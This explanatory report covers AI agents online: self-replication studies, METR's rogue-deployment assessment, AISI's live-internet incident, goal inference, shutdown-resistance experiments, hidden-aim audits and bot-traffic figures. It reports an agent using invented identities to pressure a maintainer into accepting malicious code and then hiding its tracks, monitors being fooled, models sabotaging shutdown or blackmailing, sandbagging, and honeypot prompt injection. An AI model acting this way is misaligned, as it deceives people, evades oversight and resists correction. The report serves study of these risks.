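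Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, was much more worried. He warned that a rogue AI could soon be impossible to stop because it could spread to thousands of computers, Futurism reports. His group's percentages don't establish that, because they measure whether a copy appears, not whether it survives once somebody starts looking for it. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, described self-replicating AI more modestly as "a worm with a planner attached". Worms have copied themselves between computers for decades. A planner could make one harder to contain, since it might find a way into a machine that the worm's author had never considered.

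Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, describes another experiment that makes it easier to see where such agents fail. The agent found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it in about 53% of those cases, and then copied itself 88% of the time. The chance of getting through all three stages is the product:

0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.37.

Breaking in was the main obstacle. An agent that could exploit every weakness it found would succeed about 70% of the time overall, even if it did no better at the other stages. The figure for copying overstates the agent's ability because the agent had ready-made tools for that stage.

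On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published its own experiments on badly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes, similar to those that Mirai infected. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete many of the necessary steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, and stronger models completed it in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some of the security steps.

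Anthropic forecast that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. It expected small "weight-based" replicators soon afterwards, presumably meaning agents that carry their own model, so that no vendor can cut them off. It thought these agents would be hard to shut down but would probably spread slowly. Anthropic competes with developers of open-weight models, and its chief executive had called for an industry slowdown a month earlier, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the experiments.

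In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could make AI hard to control. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it measured all of it, and whether its results were likely to hold outside the laboratory. None of the 19 scored highly on the last question. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies of it in the review had conflicting results.

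Their review covers models up to mid-2025. The 2026 experiments add evidence that agents can replicate, but they have the same weakness. Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers can ever fully remove this weakness for the most dangerous abilities. The most realistic test would be to release a self-copying agent on the internet and see whether anyone could stop it, which nobody should do.

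### METR's assessment of agents inside AI companies

An agent that already works inside an AI company runs on the company's hardware, so it doesn't need to earn money or rent a server, but it must evade the company's staff. In early 2026 METR examined whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR was given access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw chains of thought. The four companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents were able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity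 (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards).

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

METR drew its evidence on motive largely from incidents, because it gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The standard for "motive" in this sense is therefore quite easy to meet, since an agent could start unauthorised copies of itself because they would help with its work, without aiming to keep running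 after the work ends.

To test whether a misbehaving model could evade monitoring, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as one, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private notes. If the monitors had covered those notes too, they would have caught the scheme almost immediately. The models METR examined had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so a company that read their chains of thought would have had something like the researcher's notes.

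METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. An agent can start a small deployment if nobody happens to be looking, but to keep it going, the agent has to outwit people who are looking for it. These agents were bad at stealth and at anticipating an adversary, among other things. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

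METR had more independence than in its earlier work with companies, since none of the four companies could veto the public report. METR disclosed that any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers would never learn that it had taken part, and that companies could redact what they had supplied. It also disclosed that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim if the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main findings. METR stands by its conclusions, but they apply only to agents inside AI companies. If an agent ran on a criminal's server, no security team would be reading its reasoning, though someone would still have to pay for the server.

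### The UK institute's live-internet runs

In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face intrusion, AISI learned by accident how some agents behave on the real internet while it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It tested seven models on the ranges in 122 runs, deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took outside the test, on the live internet, in 10 of the runs.

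| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine runs out of 43 would be a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves like this, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them.

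In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer was in much the same position as the one who dealt with rowan-k, but with pressure from several invented people. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

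AISI attributed part of the behaviour to its own choices. It ran the models with their filters off, which the public cannot do, and it did not tell the agents to stay away from real people or to avoid deceiving them. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompts do not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

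AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. The activity began on 25 July, and the institute discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then ended every run within an hour, which they could do because the machines were theirs. The quick shutdown therefore does not show how long such agents would last if defenders had to find them first.

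AISI attributes all this to the agents trying to solve the challenge. None of them tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems, and AISI reported no attempt by an agent to copy itself or avoid being switched off. The accounts left for later agents outlasted the agent that made them, but they were also meant to help solve the challenge. Even with transcripts of the runs, AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed that the maintainer was part of a fictional test.

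## Why an agent's conduct does not settle what it wants

Even complete transcripts were not enough to establish what AISI's agent believed, and a maintainer who has only the messages has far less evidence. Better records would help her, but some uncertainty would remain because agents with different aims can behave identically.

### What "wants" can mean

An agent does not need an inner life to have an aim. The aim behind its actions can come from its operator's instructions, tendencies it acquired in training, a text it has read and obeyed, or a role it is playing.

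Any of these could explain the twelve insistent messages from rowan-k, the account in the earlier example. The operator may have told the agent to get its change accepted by March. The operator may instead have asked only for the code, and the model pressed on because its developer had rewarded it for finishing tasks. The agent may have read advice to follow up often in the library's contributor guide and treated it as an order. Or the system prompt may describe the agent as a relentless release manager, and the model writes what such a person would write.

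*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) recommends the language of role-play because it lets people discuss an agent's goals without attributing human goals to it. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so it tends to stay in the character the text has established. Science fiction is full of computers that attack people to save themselves, and a suitably prompted agent may play that part.

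The model doesn't commit to one character in advance, either. The paper illustrates this with a game of twenty questions in which the model "thinks of" an object for the player to guess. If the player gives up and asks for the object, then has the model generate that answer again, it sometimes names a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Unless the model wrote the object down somewhere, it had never settled on one. Similarly, an investigator who asks what an agent had in mind may be asking about something that was never settled.

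Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models that had not been through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that now shapes most agents. It can leave a model with tendencies that persist whatever role it is playing, such as the cheating METR saw on hard tasks. Shanahan and colleagues also accept that once an agent can send email, it starts to seem unimportant whether the agent is self-interested or only playing a self-interested character.

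Several of these influences can act on one agent at once. Suppose an operator tells an agent to win approval for a change, its training discourages lying, and a comment in the project's files contains an instruction to post the code elsewhere. The agent might write two honest messages, post the code elsewhere, and then go back to seeking approval. No single aim would explain all of these actions. *The Shadow Self* (2026), which classifies the motives behind agents' misbehaviour, separates self-interest, such as seeking power or cutting corners, from outside pressure, but acknowledges that resistance to shutdown can come from either.

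### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's goal from its behaviour. The goal is represented by a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the behaviour by a policy, which specifies what the agent does in each situation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and found that the same policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. One of these functions gives every action zero, so all policies do equally well under it.

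More observation removes some of this ambiguity. An agent that reads web pages about water utilities and skips the rest may be looking for pages on that subject, or just for long pages, if the water pages so far have all been long. Seeing whether it also reads a few short pages about water utilities would distinguish the two.

Ng and Russell assumed that the agent was good at getting what it wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and all its mistakes:

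π = *p*(*R*).

The observer sees π and wants to know *R*, but doesn't know *p* either. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward function as if its sign were reversed, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*) = π.

The planner −*p* with the reward −*R* therefore fits the behaviour π exactly as well as the planner *p* with the reward *R*. So does a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π, combined with a reward of zero.

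For the agent above, (*p*, *R*) might mean that it wants water pages and knows how to get them. Under (−*p*, −*R*), it wants to avoid water pages and makes the worst possible choice every time. If the planner ignores rewards, the agent has no goal and follows a rule to open water pages. All three accounts predict every click. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an observer who knows the agent's complete policy cannot tell them apart, so watching for longer would not help. They also prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough.

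Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists' frequent preference for the simplest theory that fits does not justify rejecting the account of the hopelessly incompetent agent, though most people would reject it at once. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program, so the absurd account is about as simple as the sensible one. The account with no goal is close to the shortest possible, since its program only has to reproduce the behaviour. A sensible account is probably longer, they argue, because it also has to specify which of the agent's choices are mistakes and how bad they are.

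That last step is a conjecture, because the sensible account may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. The argument may also prove too much, since a physicist could likewise replace the laws of nature with a bare list of everything that happens, and few people think this makes simplicity useless in physics. The objection is weaker against the reversed pair, because two minus signs add almost no complexity, however complicated the behaviour is.

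This matters only because investigators have seen the agent in just a few situations and have to use a supposed goal to guess what it would do in others.

### Assumptions about people and assumptions about AI

People often agree about what someone else intends. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them.

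A common one in this field is that agents choose better options more often, but not always. In its usual form, the probability of choosing an action *a* is proportional to exp(*βV*(*a*)), where *V*(*a*) is the action's value to the agent and *β* measures how reliably it picks the best option. Suppose the agent opens a water page nine times out of ten and skips it once. Then

exp(*β*(*V*<sub>open</sub> − *V*<sub>skip</sub>)) = 9,

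so *β* times the difference in value is ln 9, or about 2.2. The reversed account drops out, because it would need the agent to prefer worse options. An agent that valued both actions equally would open half the pages, so that account fits badly too. The observer still can't tell a strong desire from a weak one without knowing *β*.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly how much ambiguity about an agent's preferences remains under the most common assumptions about how preferences produce behaviour. It also derives conditions for how far a real agent can depart from the assumed behaviour before the inference goes wrong. For AI agents, those conditions may matter more than the remaining ambiguity, since nobody has established that the usual assumptions describe such agents well.

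Researchers have applied these methods to language models with some success. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) describes reward functions inferred from models trained on human feedback. They came close to human judgments, but other reward functions could explain the same outputs. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) measures that uncertainty by computing a probability for each possible reward function. If the probabilities are widely spread, many different goals fit what the model did. In both cases, researchers can study many of the model's outputs, whereas a site owner may have only one afternoon of logged requests.

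Some everyday assumptions about people don't hold for AI agents. A person who writes twelve messages in a week presumably cares about the answer, since writing them takes time and risks embarrassment, but an agent can write them for a few cents. If a burglar picks a difficult lock and then leaves a wallet behind, detectives may suspect that someone planted it. But a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks easier, so a clumsy mistake after a skilful intrusion is little evidence of intent. A person is also the same person the next day, whereas an agent may start its next session with new instructions and no memory of the last one.

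Someone usually started the agent and gave it a task, so an investigator can begin by assuming, more safely than with a person, that its actions serve some task. This assumption is less reliable for an abandoned agent or one following instructions from a web page.

### Why different goals lead to the same early steps

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, a theory known as instrumental convergence. For example, a thief's agent and a weather archivist's agent might both hide a backup.

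The theory is mainly known as a reason to fear capable AI, but it also implies that an agent's goal is hard to infer from its early actions. An agent that opens an email account, saves its notes on a second machine and looks for a faster server could be preparing a fraud or starting a long literature search. The steps that distinguish the two come later, when a fraud would be closer to causing harm.

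### A worked example with a water utility

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change an analyst's mind. The numbers in this example are invented. An unknown agent is reading public pages about a town's water utility. An analyst thinks that somebody is testing the agent (probability 0.60), that a company is collecting data to sell (0.35), or that somebody is doing reconnaissance for an attack (0.05). After each observation, the analyst multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the observed conduct under that explanation, then divides each result by their total so that the new probabilities add up to one.

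At first the agent reads about tariffs and opening hours. This is equally likely under all three explanations, so even a thousand such pages would not change the probabilities the analyst assigns to them.

Then the agent starts looking for the names of the plant's operating staff and the make of its control equipment. Suppose the chance of its doing this is 2% if it is a test run, 5% if it is a commercial scraper and 40% if it is doing reconnaissance.

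| Explanation | Probability before | Likelihood of the conduct | Product | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test run | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.0120 | about 24% |
| Commercial scraper | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0175 | about 35% |
| Reconnaissance | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.0200 | about 40% |

Reconnaissance is now the leading explanation, with a probability of about 40%, eight times what it was before, but it is still more likely to be wrong than right. The utility has good reason to check its defences, which costs little, but it does not have good reason to tell the police that it has found an attacker.

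The answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities, which are mostly guesswork for a new kind of agent. If the analyst had given reconnaissance a starting probability of 1% and kept the other two in proportion, its final probability would be about 12%. Starting at 20% would give 76%.

The likelihoods are just as uncertain. Some test runs measure hacking ability, and METR read the Hugging Face intrusion as the work of agents that mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored. If a test run were as likely as an attacker to produce this conduct, the probability of a test run would rise to about 86%, and reconnaissance would fall to 7%. The utility would still have reason to worry, since an agent on a test can do real damage.

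An analyst can also easily count the same evidence twice. If the agent makes the same searches about a second utility and the analyst treats them as independent evidence, the estimated probability of reconnaissance rises to about 88%. But one line in the agent's instructions may have caused both sets of searches, in which case the second set adds almost no evidence.

### Experiments on resisting shutdown

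Researchers who control an agent's instructions can change them and watch what happens, which the analyst cannot do. Palisade had reported that several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a set of maths problems. This looked like evidence of a drive to survive. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* reports a similar test by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version of the test, and counted the model as complying only if it accepted the shutdown immediately.

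| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied |
| --- | --- |
| Shutdown notice arrives in the middle of the task | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a shutdown and tell the model to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions also put shutdown ahead of every other instruction | 100% |
| As above, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

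If the model had placed a high value on its own survival, the threat to wipe it should have changed its behaviour. The team concluded that the model was trying to finish the maths and was unsure which instruction took priority. Its written reasoning supported this conclusion, expressing doubt about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle in 89% of the cases where it was warned and still failed to comply. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting under the clearer instructions.

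The result depends on the exact wording. Palisade's attempts to clarify the instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, which differed greatly in how often they resisted. The models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to carry more authority. The DeepMind team accepts that this variation could mask a weak preference for staying on.

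Readers of the DeepMind post disagreed about what would count as instrumental convergence. One argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish a task is following the reasoning the theory predicts, and that it could rediscover this reasoning in every new session without any lasting wish to survive. A defender of the post replied that an aim that comes from the instructions is much less dangerous, since better instructions can remove it. This is a good point about agents whose operators are paying attention. But someone who meets an unattributed agent can't rewrite its instructions, so for them resistance to shutdown is equally hard to stop whether it comes from the instructions or from a lasting wish to survive.

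The wording of prompts may not explain every case. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which self-preserving behaviour almost disappeared when prompts stopped stressing the goal's importance. It also describes experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz that used no such language, in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials if the two had a history of friendly dealings. It is hard to see how this helped it finish a task. The model may have learned something like loyalty in training, or it may have been playing the role of a loyal friend.

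### Games in which auditors search for a hidden aim

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a secret aim or habit and another group tries to find it. Since the first group knows the answer, the game measures how well the second group's methods work.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, including by exploiting the graders' known quirks, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams then examined the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. This suggests that access made the difference, although with only four teams, differences in skill could also explain the result.

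Anthropic later gave the same challenge to AI auditors, which can repeat it any number of times with no memory of the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single auditor succeeded 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many auditors raised the rate to 42%. The most useful tools were a search of the training data and methods for examining the model's internal workings, neither of which an outsider has. Anthropic had used this challenge while developing the auditors, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

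In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of the exercise. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. That score is generous, because the auditor made ten guesses per run and needed only one to be right.

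The best tool raised the rate to 58%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Tools for looking inside the model did less well, and they made the auditor slightly worse on average when the models had the strongest training against confession. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's earlier result, but the models were different, and the *AuditBench* auditor was fairly small and had no training data to search. Tools also distracted it, and it sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right clue.

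One of the hidden behaviours would be especially hard for a stranger to notice, because the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The chatting auditor rarely found this. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the auditor succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two such models, because the models kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

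Every model in *AuditBench* had something for auditors to find, so the benchmark could not measure false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had auditors decide which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately hiding an ability during a test, and included models that were not sandbagging. This is a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since a model can answer wrongly because it lacks the skill or because it aims to fail.

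After 160 hours of work, the auditors judged only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers (models that deliberately underperform) and accused all three innocent models, partly because the other team had given those models odd habits, such as switching languages. When the auditors were allowed to train the models further, they got two of the five right. Training on a single worked example could bring out a sandbagger's full ability, but training sometimes improved innocent models too. The game involved only one team of auditors, and their opponents were trying to fool them. An agent with an accidental fault might be easier to judge.

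Auditors do better when the model isn't hiding anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic without teaching them to conceal it, and mixed them with two benign models. A human auditor, helped by an AI, classified all five correctly within two hours. The AI's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the clear evidence against the other two was hard to spot among roughly 2,100 test conversations. The human found that evidence by reading the strangest conversations.

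### What an outsider has to do without

Even the weakest auditor in these games had far more control than the maintainer who hears from rowan-k. An auditor limited to chatting could still write the model's system prompt and start new conversations. The maintainer sees one conversation, and someone else wrote the agent's instructions and may be reading her replies.

If she learned which model rowan-k used, she could rent or download it and send it the same messages many times, which would tell her something about its tendencies. She would still lack the agent's instructions, its memory and everything it had read. If the operator had retrained the model, she would also be testing a different model from the one the agent used.

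She could also ask the agent what it is trying to do, but a model may get even its own name wrong. The *AuditBench* models rarely disclosed their hidden behaviour. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, it often reported faults it did not have, and the auditor's success rate fell to 22.3%.

A model's chain of thought can reveal motives that are not apparent from its conduct. In one test by Treutlein and colleagues, an employee demanded that a saboteur model release another AI model without permission. It refused, which by itself would have counted in its favour. In its chain of thought, however, it referred to a hidden goal of sabotage and considered that, if this was a test, refusing might earn it trust and more freedom to do damage later.

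Agents may also behave differently if they can tell they are being tested, and most tests are easy to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how well automated audits could pass for real use. The audits scored 4.6% on average, and 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tools and code to work with. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring for that one kind of misconduct.

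A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of why it acts. In 2025 Anthropic gave two models questions with hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. OpenAI found in the same year that a model penalised in training for reasoning about cheating could learn to cheat without writing about it. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform may not need to reason about it. When a model has to reason in writing to solve a hard problem, investigators have more evidence to examine, but the reasoning can still leave out the main reason for the model's actions.

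Sometimes an agent's reasoning is readable but offers too many motives to show which one drove its conduct. A reply to *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* cites a 2025 experiment by Anthropic in which models at a fictional company learned that they were about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Most of them blackmailed the executive, even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement would have the same aims. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others wrote that they had served the company well, so losing them must be bad for it, and some questioned the executive's account of the new model. Anthropic had written the instructions and could read the models' reasoning, but it could say only that it suspected a combination of motives.

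## Measurements of how many agents are online and who runs them

Nobody keeps a register of the AI agents on the internet. Most of the available figures come from companies that handle traffic between websites and their visitors and sort the requests for pages, images and other content. These companies call any program that makes requests automatically a bot, and most bots are not AI agents. Search engines have used crawlers since the 1990s to copy pages for their indexes, and AI companies use similar programs to collect training data. A crawler follows links by fixed rules and does not choose its actions to reach a goal.

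### Cloudflare's crossover

On 3 June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people online. Cloudflare carries traffic for millions of websites, and its public tracker showed bots making 57.6% of requests, according to IBM's *The web’s top user?* The headline of SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) conflated bots with AI agents.

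The flyingpenguin blog post *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* objects that the figure covers only requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure. It notes that the same tracker showed traffic to be about two-thirds human across all types of request. The shares differ because a person's browser also fetches a page's images and scripts, which many crawlers skip. Suppose people open 40 pages, each with nine images and scripts, while crawlers fetch the HTML of 60 pages and nothing else. Bots then make 60% of the HTML requests but only 13% of all requests (60 of 460).

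HTML requests are arguably the better guide to how many pages each group visits, so "lying" seems too strong. The claim that this was the first time is harder to defend. In *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*, Belson (2025) found that non-AI bots made half of all HTML requests at the start of 2025, seven percentage points more than people did. Including AI bots and Google's crawler, the automated share was already about 57%, almost exactly what Prince announced seventeen months later. It had fallen to 53% by December 2025. Cloudflare may have changed how it classifies requests between Belson's count and Prince's, but the automated share seems to rise and fall rather than to have crossed a threshold once.

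AI bots made up 4.2% of HTML requests on average in 2025, slightly less than Google's crawler alone. Most of them were collecting training data. The category closest to agents is what Belson calls "user action", in which a bot visits a page because someone has asked a chatbot a question. It grew more than 21-fold between January and early December, but training traffic at its peak was 32 times as large.

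Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (September 2026) reports that AI agents were the fastest-growing part of the company's traffic. Rzeczpospolita's *Maszyny zdominowały internet* gives Cloudflare's figure for that growth as more than 1,700% in a year. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in these numbers because the same announcement offered site owners tools to charge agents for access.

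### Why the totals disagree

Thales, the French group that owns the security firm Imperva, analysed a full year of bot activity and put automated traffic at 53% of all traffic for 2025. It classed 40% of all traffic as bad bots, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*, and treated AI agents as a third category alongside good and bad bots. The division is awkward because an AI agent can also have a good or bad purpose. The web page that offers the report also advertises Imperva's bot protection.

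DataDome, another seller of bot protection, found half that total. It analysed trillions of requests to more than 75,000 customer sites between July 2025 and June 2026, and 26.5% came from bots and AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026). Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* reports that bots make 35% of visits to the more than 5,000 sites it covers, all of which use the company's analytics. A program called Known Agent, apparently the company's own testing tool, makes 5.5% of those bot visits.

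| Company | Period | What it counted | Automated share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare | June 2026 | HTML requests | about 57% |
| Cloudflare | June 2026 | All requests | about one-third |
| Thales | 2025 | Traffic it observed | 53% |
| Known Agents | Rolling 90 days | Visits to 5,000 sites | 35% |
| DataDome | July 2025 to June 2026 | Requests to 75,000 sites | 26.5% |

All of these companies sell ways to track or control bots, so they benefit if customers think bots are widespread. The large differences between their totals probably have more to do with which sites they measure. Each company measures traffic only on sites that use its services, and a shop whose prices change hourly attracts more automated visitors than a local choir's site. Their commercial interest can't explain the differences, since DataDome shares it and has the lowest figure.

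### How much of the traffic comes from agents

HUMAN Security, which sells tools for controlling agents, separates agents from crawlers more carefully than most. Its *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) defines agentic AI as autonomous systems that navigate pages, fill in forms and carry out transactions. These systems produced 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025. Training crawlers produced 74%, and scrapers, which supply AI products with current information such as prices, produced 24%.

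The same report gives the widely repeated figure that agentic traffic grew 7,851% in a year, or about 80-fold, from what it says was a very low base. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, HUMAN's chief executive says that about 2% of the online traffic the company observed was agentic. If he meant the report's 1.7% figure, he misstated it, because that is a share of AI-driven traffic only. If AI-driven traffic were a tenth of all traffic, agents would account for 0.17% of the total.

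DataDome's more recent numbers have a similar labeling problem. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, but that total includes crawlers, and two crawlers run by Meta made 12.4 billion of the requests. Agentic browsers, which let a model click and type on websites, made 58.2 million requests in September. Three months at that rate would be about 0.7% of the quarter's total.

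That small category is growing quickly, however. It made 12.5 million requests in August, and the total more than tripled in September even without Muse, a personal agent that Meta made fully available on 22 September. Muse accounted for a third of September's traffic, and 8.9% of a sample of its requests reached sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms. Known Agents has a category for agents that operate a real web browser, but it is not among the top types in the company's index, which go down to 0.2% of bot traffic.

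HUMAN attributes about 69% of AI-driven traffic in 2025 to OpenAI, 16% to Meta and 11% to Anthropic. (One of its charts gives OpenAI 61.9%, but the figures for OpenAI's individual bots add up to 69%.) HUMAN calls these companies operators, but its traffic figures contain no information about the people who set the tasks, such as someone who asks ChatGPT to compare flights.

### Palisade's decoy servers

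Traffic companies rely heavily on names and network addresses, which an intruder can hide. Palisade Research tried testing visitors directly. In October 2024 its researchers Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov described a honeypot, a decoy server that looks badly protected. It has no legitimate users, so anyone who logs in is either an intruder or there by mistake.

The decoy showed its visitors text containing hidden instructions for a language model, such as to reply with a particular meaningless command. An ordinary attack script would ignore these instructions, but a model might follow them, for the same reason that prompt injection works on legitimate agents. A curious person might follow them too, so the researchers also timed the replies. They treated a reply within about 1.5 seconds as a sign of a model, since a human would need longer to read the instructions and type.

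In its first three months the project recorded about 8.1 million attacks and eight potential AI agents. By the spring of 2025 it had recorded more than 11 million attacks, but still only eight potential agents. MIT Technology Review reported that only two had passed both tests, and that their connections appeared to come from Hong Kong and Singapore. The other six followed the instruction but took too long.

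Eight in 11 million is less than one in a million, but this is the share of attempts, not attackers, and a single simple script can make thousands of attempts. The count also leaves out any agent whose model recognised the trick. The 1.5-second limit could miss newer agents, since many newer models write out their reasoning before they act and could easily take longer. An agent sent to attack one particular company would have no reason to visit a decoy. The experiment is good evidence that AI agents were rare among the intruders attacking easy targets in late 2024 and early 2025, before most of the agents now in use appeared.

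### What the AI Agent Index counts

The index by Staufer and colleagues counts products. Its 2025 edition, published in February 2026, covers 30, down from 67 in the first edition a year earlier because the selection was narrower. At most nine of the 30 had a documented practice of identifying themselves as AI to outsiders by default.

The index lists each product once, however many people use it, so it cannot show how common undisclosed agents are. It does show that a person can use a well-known commercial agent, without trying to hide it, and still leave the recipient no reliable sign that an agent was involved. Its information stops at the end of 2025, a few weeks before a program that people run for themselves became the best-known agent on the internet.

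### OpenClaw

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released that program in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It became Moltbot and then OpenClaw within a few days in late January 2026. The owner installs it on a computer or rented server, connects it to a model, and gives it orders through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. OpenClaw can read files, run commands and use a browser, and it keeps its memory in ordinary text files. A timer called the heartbeat wakes it at intervals to check for tasks, so it can act without being asked.

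Nobody has to register an installation of OpenClaw, and anyone may copy and alter the program. To a website, an OpenClaw agent looks like a browser on a home internet connection or a rented server. Model vendors could not supply a full count either, because some owners run the model themselves.

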